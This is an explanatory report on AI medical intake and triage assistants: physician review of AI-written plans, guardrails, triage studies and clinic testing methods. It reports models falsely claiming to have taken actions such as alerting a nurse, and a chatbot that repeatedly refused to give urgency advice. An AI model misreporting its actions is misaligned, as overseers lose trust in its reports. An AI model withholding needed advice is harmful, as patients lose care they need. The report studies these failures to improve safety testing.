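Accountability is clearest when a physician approves the diagnosis and plan before the patient sees them. In the g-AMIE study, this review took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. In interviews, however, the physicians said editing was mentally demanding, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long.

A message can be wrong even after a physician approves it. The physicians released 93.3% of g-AMIE's messages, with or without edits, but independent evaluators rated the whole process poor or worse in 20% of scenarios. On their scale, "poor" meant at least one clinically significant error that the physician failed to correct, or that came with a wrong decision about what to send. The physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 6.7% of scenarios and worsened them in 21.7%.

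These numbers may understate how well experienced reviewers perform. Nobody had trained the physicians for the task, and they could do little beyond sending a message or asking for another consultation. Some of the apparent decline may also be disagreement between doctors. But a clinic shouldn't assume that a physician's signature removes the errors in an AI-written plan.

A busy clinician may not read the material. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, doctors reported in 16 of 60 returned surveys that they hadn't had a chance to review AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. This did little harm because the doctor was about to see the patient anyway. But in a system where nothing happens until a physician approves it, the patient has to wait until the physician reads the transcript.

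Release also covers only the final message. During intake, g-AMIE's replies reach the patient without anyone reading them, so the conversation still depends on the instructions and the guardrail. A clinic could extend human review to the chat. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan. A general practitioner assigned to each conversation must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over. Mo also excludes many high-risk conversations. A patient can still read bad advice and act on it within those 15 minutes.

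### The cost of withholding too much

A stricter guardrail can keep more misleading statements from patients, but it can also harm them by withholding useful information. This harm is easier to overlook because patients rarely complain about information they never received.

Even a small rate of false alarms affects many conversations. The 100 labelled AMIE conversations had about 13 turns each. If a guardrail wrongly flagged 4% of harmless replies, and the errors were independent, it would remove or change at least one harmless reply in about 41% of 13-reply conversations. Most of those changes would be trivial, but some would make the assistant evasive about ordinary questions, and a patient who gets no useful answer may turn to an unrestricted general chatbot.

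One exchange in the g-AMIE study shows how a strict guardrail could withhold useful information from a patient. After a miscarriage, she didn't understand a laboratory report that called the pregnancy a "complete mole". A nurse practitioner explained that such pregnancies are never viable and can be associated with cancer, and that her obstetrician should be monitoring her hormone level. The evaluator didn't rate this as definite advice, but a strict guardrail might well have removed it. Because the patient already had the diagnosis, removing the explanation would have protected her from very little, and it could have left her unaware that she needed monitoring.

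A clinic could reduce this drawback by letting the assistant explain a diagnosis that a clinician has already given, but not suggest a new one. This rule could fail if a patient misreads a report or repeats a friend's guess as a diagnosis, but it would still allow much of the useful explanation.

A guardrail does far more harm when it blocks emergency advice. g-AMIE's definition would allow it to delete a model's correct instruction to call an ambulance.

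Vague safety advice can fail in a similar way. *CareGuardAI* uses a reply that recommends medical attention if symptoms "persist or worsen" as an example of a safe response. That advice is sensible for a cold, but it tells patients with possible heart symptoms to wait when they should act before the symptoms get worse.

The most dependable arrangement is probably to handle emergencies with fixed rules instead of the guardrail. When a patient reports a listed red flag, the system would immediately send an emergency message that clinicians have approved word for word, without waiting for a rewrite or a physician's release. It would alert the duty nurse at the same time. Approved text works best in emergencies because the clinic can foresee exactly what it needs to say. Some patients would get the message unnecessarily, and the rules would still miss red flags that patients describe in unexpected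 words.

For those cases, a second model could check for missing advice as well as forbidden advice. g-AMIE's guardrail checked only whether a reply contained something to remove, so it was not designed to catch the error when the system told a patient with possible internal bleeding to wait for an email. Hippocratic AI's Polaris, a system for lower-risk tasks such as follow-up after a hospital stay, includes a separate agent that monitors the conversation for safety concerns. An intake assistant could use such an agent to check after every patient message whether a nurse should take over immediately.

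## How well do AI systems recognise who needs urgent care?

AI systems are good at recognising from a patient's words that she needs urgent care when her emergency resembles a textbook case. They do worse when the danger lies in how an illness is developing, or in a detail that the patient mentions late. It is hard to say how much worse, because the measured error rate can more than double when researchers change only the required answer format.

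### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

The best-known result comes from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, in which Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health within days of its launch in January. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests. They collected 960 answers by running each of these 60 versions in 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and gender, whether someone close to the patient had played the symptoms down, and whether the patient had trouble getting to care.

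Each prompt told the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. Three physicians had set the correct levels. Half of the vignettes had a single correct level, and the chatbot did best in the middle of the scale:

| Correct level | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
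| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The widely reported 51.6% in the last row comes from four vignettes about two illnesses. The chatbot under-escalated a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin, in five of 32. After a peer reviewer questioned the small sample, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta). The chatbot recommended the emergency department in all 128 answers about these. Across all six illnesses, it under-escalated in about one answer in six, so the rate depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers included.

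The asthma answers are still worrying. In its explanations, ChatGPT Health identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, but it then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the chatbot struggled when there was an "element of time", meaning it misjudged how long a patient could wait.

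More information usually helped. In the cases with a single correct level, the chatbot was right 77.9% of the time with measurements and 54.6% without them. For ketoacidosis, however, it got every answer right from symptoms alone but made five errors when given blood results, and its explanations cited normal kidney function and steady vital signs as reassuring.

The chatbot sent 95.3% of the patients who could have stayed at home to a doctor when they reported only symptoms, compared with 34.4% when they supplied measurements. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that it never sent them to an emergency department, so these errors would increase demand for appointments more than for emergency care. An intake assistant would probably face the same problem, since most people who write to a clinic have no recent blood results.

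#### When a relative plays the symptoms down

In half of the variants, the patient mentioned that family or friends had downplayed the symptoms. In the borderline cases, for which the physicians accepted either of two adjacent levels, the chatbot's answer shifted from its usual level 13.3% of the time with such a remark and 3.3% without it, an odds ratio of 11.7.

The practical effect was smaller than that ratio suggests. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, which the abstract describes as the majority. The chatbot stayed within the accepted range in about 462 of 480 borderline answers, so at least 22 of the 40 shifts ended at a level the physicians considered reasonable. In the clear-cut urgent cases, the remark made no significant difference.

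The tests found no significant effect of race or gender either, but they can't rule one out. The estimate for Black patients was compatible with anything from half to more than seven times the odds of under-escalation.

#### Crisis messages

ChatGPT Health is meant to show people at risk of suicide a message directing them to a crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, and the message appeared in 41 of 224 answers. In one scenario, the patient had identified a method. The message appeared in all 16 answers when that vignette contained only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included blood results and vital signs.

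The alerts appeared in 16 of 96 answers to patients who had identified a method and in 25 of 128 answers to the others, which are similar rates. Two scenarios accounted for 39 of the 41 alerts. These counts don't quite support the description of the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk" in *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution. "Unpredictable" fits the data better, and that is still a serious problem. A clinic whose software attaches recent test results to every conversation could switch off a safeguard without noticing.

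An OpenAI spokesperson objected to the study's design, telling Medical Economics that the product is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for a single recommendation from a single prompt. A peer reviewer had made a similar point before publication and suggested letting the chatbot answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they had tested no other wording, but argued that real patients would give messier and less complete accounts, so the true error rate was unlikely to be lower.

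### The same emergencies in other formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much the format mattered. They gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the plainest variant of the 60 vignettes, with no reassuring relative and no barrier to care. They used the original prompt and three alternatives. In one, they kept the original wording but removed the instructions about how to answer. In the other two, they rewrote each case as a message a patient might send, with the same facts, and asked for either a free answer or a single letter. A physician checked the rewritten messages.

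| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all 60 cases | Under-escalation, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with an explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's message | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but the under-escalation rate for the four emergencies ranged from 17% to 50%. With the original prompt, all eight misses came from the asthma case that included no measurements. ChatGPT Health had missed one of the four emergencies in this plainest variant, so 25% is the fair comparison for the 17%, rather than 52%.

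The replies themselves are less alarming than the free-text result. Two of the tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, converted each reply into a letter, following instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore any advice about what to do if things changed. They scored every free-text miss as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". Yet the replies to the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis told him to check his glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't take them. The scale had no level for "today", so the scoring models chose the next less urgent one.

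In the emergency cases, 34 of the 48 free-text replies made emergency care depend on something the patient still had to check or report. Across all 60 cases, 60% of replies did this and 37% asked the patient a question. A telephone nurse would do the same and then wait for the answer, but the test ended after one reply.

Conditional advice like this is reasonable for someone who has a glucose meter and reads the whole message. It is riskier in a booking system, because the software might reduce "be seen today, or go to emergency if your ketones are high" to an appointment tomorrow afternoon. That would turn a defensible reply into the error that the score measures.

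#### What the replication changes

The replication refutes the idea that current models in general miss half of all emergencies. The rate moves from 21% to 50% when the same message calls for a free-text answer instead of a letter, so it can't be a fixed property of the models. The replication also weakens the standard behind the original figure. A co-author, the physician who audited a sample of the replies, didn't agree that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department immediately. That is one doctor's opinion against three, but the asthma cases account for 28 of the original 33 misses.

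However, format can't explain all of ChatGPT Health's errors. When the asthma vignette included measurements, the six models chose the emergency department in all 12 answers to the original prompt. ChatGPT Health received the same prompt and chose the slower option in 13 of the 16 variants, including the plainest. The difference must come from the product or the model inside it, which is recorded in the original study log as a version of GPT-5 mini. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't investigate further because they had no access to the product in Australia. They also didn't test the crisis messages.

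The replication also doesn't show that the models' advice is safe. The auditing physician rated 20 of 23 sampled replies as clinically safe, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues warn against treating such a small sample as proof. The models wrote a new reply for each format, so the experiment can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how it was scored.

An earlier experiment by the same team suggested the opposite. The team used an asthma case of its own. When the models had to pick a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. In free text, all three recommended it in 25 of 25 answers each. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. In a first version of the paper, the team concluded that format, not capability, caused the failures and that natural conversation restored performance. It narrowed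 both claims after the larger experiment.

In free text, the models were right in 84.7% of cases with measurements but only 72.6% of those with symptoms alone, a difference that bears directly on intake. Their errors were mostly too cautious when they had measurements but leaned slightly towards under-escalation when they had only symptoms. Telling the models to consider separately how serious a condition might be and how soon someone must see the patient seemed to help. With that instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0%, the highest score in the paper, though from a single run.

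### Does the advice become firmer as urgency rises?

*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) tested four widely used models on 227 questions that patients had sent to online doctors. A doctor and a psychologist sorted the questions into low, intermediate and high urgency. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 each answered every question in July 2025, instructed only to be a helpful assistant.

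All four models told people to seek help immediately more often for high-urgency questions than for others, for which they mostly advised an ordinary appointment. This suggests that models can at least roughly rank real messages by urgency.

But 97% of all answers advised consulting a professional in some form, even though a third of the questions were of low urgency. The models were therefore much better at judging how soon someone should see a doctor than whether they needed to see one at all. ChatGPT Health showed the same weakness with patients who could have stayed at home. The finding also helps to explain the fall in medical disclaimers between 2022 and 2025. Newer models may have stopped writing that they aren't doctors while still advising almost everyone to see one.

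Reis classified each answer by the most urgent advice anywhere in it, so a reply such as "see your doctor this week, but go to the emergency department if you faint" would count as urgent. The scoring models in the replication would not have counted the second half of that reply and would have recorded a less urgent level. The same reply could therefore count towards a pass on one test and a failure on the other.

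### When a member of the public uses the chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured what people decided after using a model, whereas the tests above measured what a model wrote. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked each to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

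When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. Using the models did not help people choose the right level of care, since the control group chose about as well. It seemed to make them worse at working out what might be wrong, since the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

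#### Where the information got lost

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, well below their score when working alone, partly because users left out information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never mentioned any further symptoms. People without medical training don't know which details matter, and the models often failed to ask.

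The other failure happened after the model had given the right answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Users had to choose among them, and 38.7% of the conditions they finally listed were correct, only slightly higher than the share among the models' suggestions. Some users had narrowed the discussion by asking closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause.

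Small differences in wording also changed the advice users received. Two users sent very similar messages describing symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

An intake assistant could avoid part of this problem by asking for the facts instead of waiting for the patient to volunteer them, and by sending its conclusions to a nurse instead of leaving the patient to pick from a list. But when the patient needs an ambulance, they still have to believe the message and call one.

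The models date from 2024, and newer ones would very likely score higher when tested alone. It is less certain that their users would also do better, because users can still leave out symptoms however much the model knows. The participants were healthy people paid £2.25, so they had less reason than real patients to describe everything carefully, though they were also calmer.

Bean and colleagues then replaced the people with a language model that played the patient. These simulated users chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time, compared with 43% for all human participants. Their answers were also far more uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they were right in all ten attempts or wrong in all ten. Their scores only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. Tests with simulated patients are cheap and easy to repeat, but they probably overstate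 how well an assistant would perform when it has to draw out facts from real people.

### Gathering evidence over several messages

*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models revise their judgement of urgency as a patient answers questions, as a triage nurse does. The study used 425 simulated conversations between a nurse and an emergency department patient, plus 50 written by clinicians. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, rated the patient's urgency at five successive points in each conversation, based on the conversation so far. They used the Emergency Severity Index, an American scale that runs from 1 (needs life-saving treatment now) to 5 (least urgent).

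The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, a statistic that penalises large errors more than small ones. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given the complete written record of a visit. They all did worse when given a conversation, and their scores hardly improved after the first four messages, in which the patient says why she came.

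To find out why, the researchers removed different parts of the conversations. Deleting the opening messages changed the results throughout, while deleting later ones made almost no difference. When they moved the opening to the end, the models did worse until it appeared and then recovered. The urgency levels the models assigned therefore depended almost entirely on the first complaint.

The models had detected the later evidence. When Srirag and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to list the red flags in the later messages, both found more in the most urgent cases. But in the four models whose internal probabilities the researchers could inspect, the probability of the correct level fell as the conversation went on. Longer reasoning before answering helped only one of the smaller models.

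In a final test, the models and three clinicians could decide when they had heard enough. The clinicians waited longer than the models and scored between 0.887 and 0.943 on 50 simulated conversations. The best model, Google's Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.295, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.280.

This weakness would endanger the woman with the aching jaw, who mentions the stairs only at the end. An assistant could record that remark correctly and still not change her Thursday booking.

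#### What the models asked, and what they did with the answers

In *ELICITED*, Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026) tested the interview and the decision separately. They built 4,041 conversations from records of real emergency department visits and tracked which facts the patient knew, which the nurse could already see, and which only emerged later. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, the newest models in any of these studies.

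In the interview test, each model questioned the same simulated patient for up to ten rounds. All the models had drawn out about 19% of the available facts after two rounds and about 53% after six. By the tenth round, they ranged from 58% to 68%, with GPT-5.6 at 66% and Claude Fable 5 at 64%. They did worse on past illnesses and current medicines, drawing out between 43% and 57% of the facts.

Some of the missing facts wouldn't have mattered, since a good triage interview is short and patients take many medicines that have nothing to do with the visit. Still, a blood thinner can turn a minor head injury into an emergency, so a clinic would want its assistant to ask about medicines every time. The models that gathered the most information tended to mix specific questions about symptoms with open-ended ones.

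In the decision test, every model read the same finished conversations and chose an urgency level. Depending on the model, they rated 34% to 62% of patients as less urgent than the hospital had. The share was 37% for GPT-5.6 and 41% for Claude Fable 5, although Claude Fable 5 had the best overall agreement with the hospital's levels (a weighted kappa of 0.52). MedGemma-1.5-4B, a small medical model, interviewed well, drawing out 68% of the facts, but judged urgency poorly, with an agreement score of only 0.12.

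These percentages are the share of all patients rated at least one level too low, so they aren't comparable with ChatGPT Health's 52%, which is a share of emergencies only. The hospital's levels are also an imperfect standard. Zhu and colleagues cite a study of more than five million emergency visits in which about 32% met the researchers' definition of mistriage, mostly because patients were rated too urgent. If nurses often rate patients too high, a model that rates them correctly will appear to rate them too low.

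That also makes the clinicians' near-perfect scores in the study by Srirag and colleagues look surprisingly high. The simulated conversations may contain stronger hints of the correct level than real ones do. If so, the gap between clinicians and models would remain, because both had the same hints, but neither score would hold in a real waiting room.

Zhu and colleagues also checked whether models stated lower confidence when they made a serious mistake, such as placing one of the most urgent patients in the two least urgent levels. Most of the models with enough such errors to compare were at least as confident in them as in their correct answers. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident when badly wrong. Once the researchers allowed for the difficulty of each case, ChatGPT Health's stated confidence didn't predict whether its answer was correct. A clinic that plans to send "uncertain"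 cases to a nurse therefore needs to check that the model is less confident when it is wrong.

### Following a nurse protocol

The models in all these tests relied mostly on their own judgement of urgency. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, gave the model a smaller job. Their system applies a commercial set of telephone triage guidelines that American nurses use, working from the note that a nurse writes during a call:

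1. A language model reads the note and extracts the patient's age, sex and reasons for calling, with the most urgent reason first.
2. A search narrows 314 adult guidelines to a shortlist, and the model picks the one that fits best.
3. The model answers every question in that guideline with yes or no. Each question belongs to a disposition, from "call 911 now" down to care at home.
4. A fixed rule takes the first "yes", starting from the most urgent level, and that question's disposition becomes the result.
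5. If the deciding question points to a more suitable guideline, the system switches to it and repeats the process.

The model never chooses the disposition, and a reviewer can trace each result to one question and one answer. One of the guideline questions covers vomit that contains red blood or looks like coffee grounds, with an exception for a few red streaks that appeared only once. NHS Pathways works on a similar principle.

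Janiszewski and colleagues tested the system on 566 written cases with 14 possible dispositions, using GPT-5.2 throughout:

| Method | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model asked directly | 47% | 10% | 44% |
| Model with web search | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| Model given the text of the selected guideline | 90% | 5% | 4% |
| Full system | 95% | 4% | 2% |

Most of the improvement came from giving the model the right guideline to read. Having it answer each question separately added another five percentage points and made the results more consistent. In a test that ran 50 of the cases ten times each, scored on five broad levels of urgency, the full system got 47 cases right in all ten runs, compared with 28 for the model when asked directly.

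The gap between 95% and 47% makes the model look worse at judging urgency than it is. When asked directly, the model had to reproduce one publisher's distinctions among 14 dispositions without having seen the guidelines. When it chose among the five broad levels instead, it was right 67% of the time. When it was wrong, it still usually overestimated urgency, as ChatGPT Health did with its home-care patients.

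#### Who wrote the test

The cases also favoured the full system. LaGrange Medical Software owns the guidelines, and its clinical team wrote and validated the cases, designing each one to test a particular guideline question. All the researchers work for Vstorm, a software company that developed the system as LaGrange's partner under a nondisclosure agreement. Both companies stand to gain if health services conclude that AI triage needs a licensed guideline.

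The researchers acknowledge the circularity and have released 50 of the cases for others to use. On those 50, the system was right 98% of the time and a panel of five nurses was right 94.4% of the time. The sample is so small that this difference amounts to about two cases.

The system did much worse on vignettes written by other people. After exclusions, it was right in 41% of cases from one older set and 58% from another, the 45 vignettes used in many studies of symptom checkers. In more than half of its errors on the first set, it found no "yes" and gave no disposition. Clinical experts judged that these vignettes contained too little information to settle without asking the patient something. That is a fair defence of the guidelines, but real patients' first messages often contain even less.

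#### Silence counts as "no"

The system can't ask questions, and it treats anything the note doesn't mention as absent. A note that says "no chest pain" and one that never mentions the chest therefore lead to the same answer. This works when a trained nurse has written a complete note, as in the test cases, but it would be dangerous after a poor interview. In the invented conversation about the aching jaw, the assistant's note left out the patient's breathlessness, so a system like this one would treat her as breathing normally.

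The models in *ELICITED* failed to discover about a third or more of the patient's facts after ten rounds, so an AI assistant can't yet be relied on to write such a note unaided. Janiszewski and colleagues are developing an interactive version that can mark an answer as unknown, then ask the caller or pass the case to a nurse. The conversation would be longer, because the system would have to settle each urgent question before moving to a less urgent one. It would ask the woman with the aching jaw about exertion before anyone offered her a Thursday appointment, provided that the guideline for jaw pain includes that question.

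## How should an assistant be tested before release and watched afterwards?

A clinic has to score scope and escalation on the same conversations, because an assistant can pass a test of one while failing the other. If it answers every message with "a nurse will read this", it never gives advice, but it never sends anyone to urgent care either. Another assistant might send the right patients to hospital but break its scope by telling patients what illness they may have. The hardest part is collecting enough emergencies, because even handling 300 in a row without a miss shows only that the true miss rate is probably below 1%.

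### Scoring both on one conversation

Suppose the clinic's emergency exception covers jaw pain with breathlessness, so the assistant must send the woman with the aching jaw to the emergency number and alert the duty nurse, without naming a condition. She has reported her breathlessness and has just mentioned the stairs. The assistant's next message could fall into any of four groups:

| | Correct escalation | Wrong escalation |
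|---|---|---|
| In scope | "Please call 999 now. I've alerted the duty nurse." | "You're booked for Thursday. A nurse will read your message." |
| Out of scope | "This may be a heart attack. Call 999 now." | "That sounds like your jaw joint. Thursday should be fine." |

A test of scope alone would pass both messages in the top row, including the one that leaves her waiting until Thursday. The message that names a heart attack breaks the scope rule but could save her life, so the clinic should publish all four counts instead of a single pass rate. Separate totals for scope and escalation can't replace these counts, because if 95% of conversations stay in scope and 95% escalate correctly, the share that do both could be anywhere from 90% to 95%.

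*SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra et al., 2026) scored scope and clinical safety on the same conversations for three WhatsApp health chatbots: a hearing service in South Africa, a diabetes coach in Kenya and a screening tool for a breathing programme in India. In one conversation, a parent described signs of meningitis in a child with an ear infection, then said the light was bothering him less. The original chatbot called this "wonderful news". The revised chatbot refused seven times to say whether the child could wait until morning. It would get full marks on a test of scope alone, but it never recommended anything more urgent than going to a clinic or pharmacy "soon".

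*PatientAgentBench* shows a similar gap in assistants that book appointments and manage prescriptions. Across ten models, triage pass rates ranged from 32% to 88%, and the assistants often carried out administrative requests without first asking about symptoms.

The clinic should also count missed and needless escalations separately. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots that missed fewer emergencies leaned more towards over-escalation.

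### Writing the patients

The clinic needs to fix test patients' answers in advance so that different assistants face the same cases. A script can divide the facts into those the patient volunteers, those she gives only if asked, and those she mentions at a set point whatever the assistant does. The woman with the aching jaw would volunteer her breathlessness, deny chest pain if asked, and mention the stairs after the booking. A second patient, identical except that her jaw hurts only when she chews and she isn't breathless, would show whether the assistant responds to the red flag or sends everyone with a sore jaw to hospital.

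The correct action can change as the patient reveals more, so raters should judge every reply, not just the last. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) has 500 cases in which the patient's information arrives in up to three stages. At each stage, the correct action is to ask for more information, suggest self-care, or recommend ordinary or urgent care.

Eleven models, given a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented, chose the right action at the final stage in 73.9% of the publicly released test cases, but at every stage in only 34.9%. Their most common mistake was recommending care too early. When they should have asked a question first, they did so only 33.5% of the time. In a real conversation, an early answer might end the exchange before the patient mentions an important detail.

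CARE-Bench gives the model only the patient's words at each stage, without the model's earlier replies. It can therefore measure timing but not scope drift, because measuring drift requires a patient who reacts to what the assistant writes.

Some test patients should argue. Mittal and colleagues found that the chatbots recognised emergencies at first, then backed down when the patient played the symptoms down. In the Kenyan service, the chatbot initially kept its escalation in only two of nine such scenarios. One patient, 18 weeks pregnant and bleeding, said that:

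- it was only a tiny amount;
- it had basically stopped, and she was seeing her midwife on Thursday;
- she didn't want to waste the hospital's time;
- she had no pain;
- her partner was still at work;
- the internet said spotting was common.

After revisions, the chatbot resisted all six arguments and maintained its escalation in every scenario of this type. But the team had used failures in these tests to guide the revisions, so the perfect result is weaker evidence of how the chatbot would handle a new argument. A clinic should hide some test cases from the people who write the assistant's instructions, and run those cases only at the end.

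Mittal and colleagues say the patients' arguments add no new clinical information. That seems too strong for "it's basically stopped", since with some other symptoms that remark would be a good reason to lower the urgency. Clinicians should decide before the test which remarks change the correct disposition, so that an assistant isn't rewarded merely for refusing to change its advice.

Other test patients should press for a diagnosis in small steps, first asking "what usually causes this?", then "so is it my jaw joint?" and then "should I worry tonight?" The same script can introduce a red-flag symptom late, since an assistant that has just offered a harmless explanation may be slower to abandon it.

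### What to record in each run

The clinic should run each test case several times because a model's answers vary. An assistant that handles a case correctly 90% of the time will probably pass a single run, but it will pass five in a row only 59% of the time. The clinic should report how many cases the assistant handled correctly in every run, along with the average pass rate.

#### Human raters

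At least two clinicians should rate the conversations independently, using the same written scope and exceptions as the assistant. Current practice is often weaker. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies and found that panels generally had five members or fewer and that many researchers wrote their own scoring rules.

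When violations are rare, raters can agree on most messages even if one of them misses every violation. If 2% of messages break the scope, a rater who never marks a violation will still agree with a careful colleague on 98% of messages. The clinic should therefore publish agreement on the messages that at least one rater marked as violations. It should also check how agreement is defined. PatientAgentBench, for example, reports 79–93% adjacent agreement, which counts scores one point apart on a five-point scale as a match.

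Raters should judge separately what the message told the patient to do and what it should have told her. The two AI judges that Fraile Navarro and colleagues used to score free-text advice disagreed on 11.5% of answers. A clinician then re-examined 15 difficult answers and agreed with at least one judge every time about what the reply recommended. But the clinician's own view of the right level fell within the test's accepted range in only six of the 15. Without the second question, the researchers might have blamed the judges for what was mostly a disagreement about which answers the test should accept.

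AI judges are still useful for screening large numbers of conversations. Hua and colleagues had two reviewers check a model's coding of 120 replies. One agreed with the model on 95% and the other on 85%, which suggests that a clinic relying on one reviewer could overestimate the model's reliability by chance.

#### Delay and handover

The clinic should separately count the messages the assistant takes to bring out a red flag and the messages it takes to escalate once the patient has mentioned it. An assistant that escalates after ten messages may have acted immediately on a late disclosure, or it may have ignored a danger the patient mentioned in the first message. In ELICITED, Zhu and colleagues log the message in which each fact first appears, which makes it possible to tell these cases apart. The clinic should also record the time in minutes, because patients may pause between messages.

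An escalation to staff succeeds only if it reaches a person. In the Kenyan service, sending a case to a clinician ended the session and returned the patient to the main menu. One simulated patient then wrote about voices telling her to harm her baby, and her message went to the menu. Another fault closed the session when a patient replied politely, even though the chatbot had just raised a concern about her blood pressure after childbirth. These faults were in the software around the model, so changing the model's instructions didn't fix them.

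The transcript alone can't show whether a handover worked. The weakest models in PatientAgentBench often claimed to have taken actions they hadn't, so the tester should count "I've alerted the duty nurse" as a success only if the alert appears in the system's log and a nurse acknowledges it. Some of these tests should run at night and at weekends, when a nurse may be slower to respond or the alert may go to an empty office.

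### How many emergencies are enough?

If an assistant misses a share *p* of emergencies, the chance that it makes no mistake in *n* independent ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

To show that an assistant misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, a clinic needs to test it on about 300 emergencies without a miss. One miss raises the requirement to about 475, and two raise it to about 630. The figure of 300 comes from the statistical rule of three, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for samples of more than 30. The paper also warns that observing no harmful events doesn't prove that a treatment is harmless.

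A good assistant could easily fail the 300-case version of the test. One that misses 0.5% of emergencies, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 without missing one. A clinic that has the resources should plan a larger test and decide beforehand how many misses it will accept. Otherwise it may be tempted to keep adding cases until the result looks good.

The 300 emergencies must also be independent, so ten runs each of 30 written cases don't count as 300. If the assistant got each case always right or always wrong, as Bean and colleagues' simulated users usually did, the 300 runs would provide about as much information as 30, and the upper bound would be about 10% instead of 1%. Researchers can account for this by treating each case as a cluster when they calculate the uncertainty, as Hua and colleagues did.

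If emergencies make up 3% of contacts, a clinic needs about 10,000 real conversations to collect 300 emergencies, and someone has to identify them. Reading all 10,000 conversations at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours. A clinic with 10,000 contacts a year would also need a year to collect them, and the developer may well have replaced the model by then.

#### From the test set back to the clinic

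Test sets contain far more emergencies than a real inbox does. This keeps the test to a practical size, but any figure that mixes emergencies with other cases will be wrong for ordinary use. Testers can correct this by calculating rates separately for emergencies and other cases, then applying them to the number of each that the clinic actually receives.

Suppose an assistant is tested on 300 emergency conversations and 300 others. It misses six of the emergencies (2%) and needlessly escalates 30 of the others (10%). It goes outside its scope in 5% of the emergency conversations and 1% of the others.

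| | Test set of 600 | 10,000 ordinary contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 300 | 300 |
| Missed emergencies | 6 | 6 |
| Needless escalations | 30 | 970 |
| Share of escalations that were needed | 91% | 23% |
| Conversations with a scope violation | 3% | 1.1% |

With the same assistant, a nurse who expected nine out of ten alerts to be real would find that about three out of four are false. The estimate of 970 false alerts is also rough, because the test included only 300 non-emergencies. The plausible range is about 640 to 1,300, so a clinic that worries about its nurses' workload needs more non-emergencies in the test as well as more emergencies.

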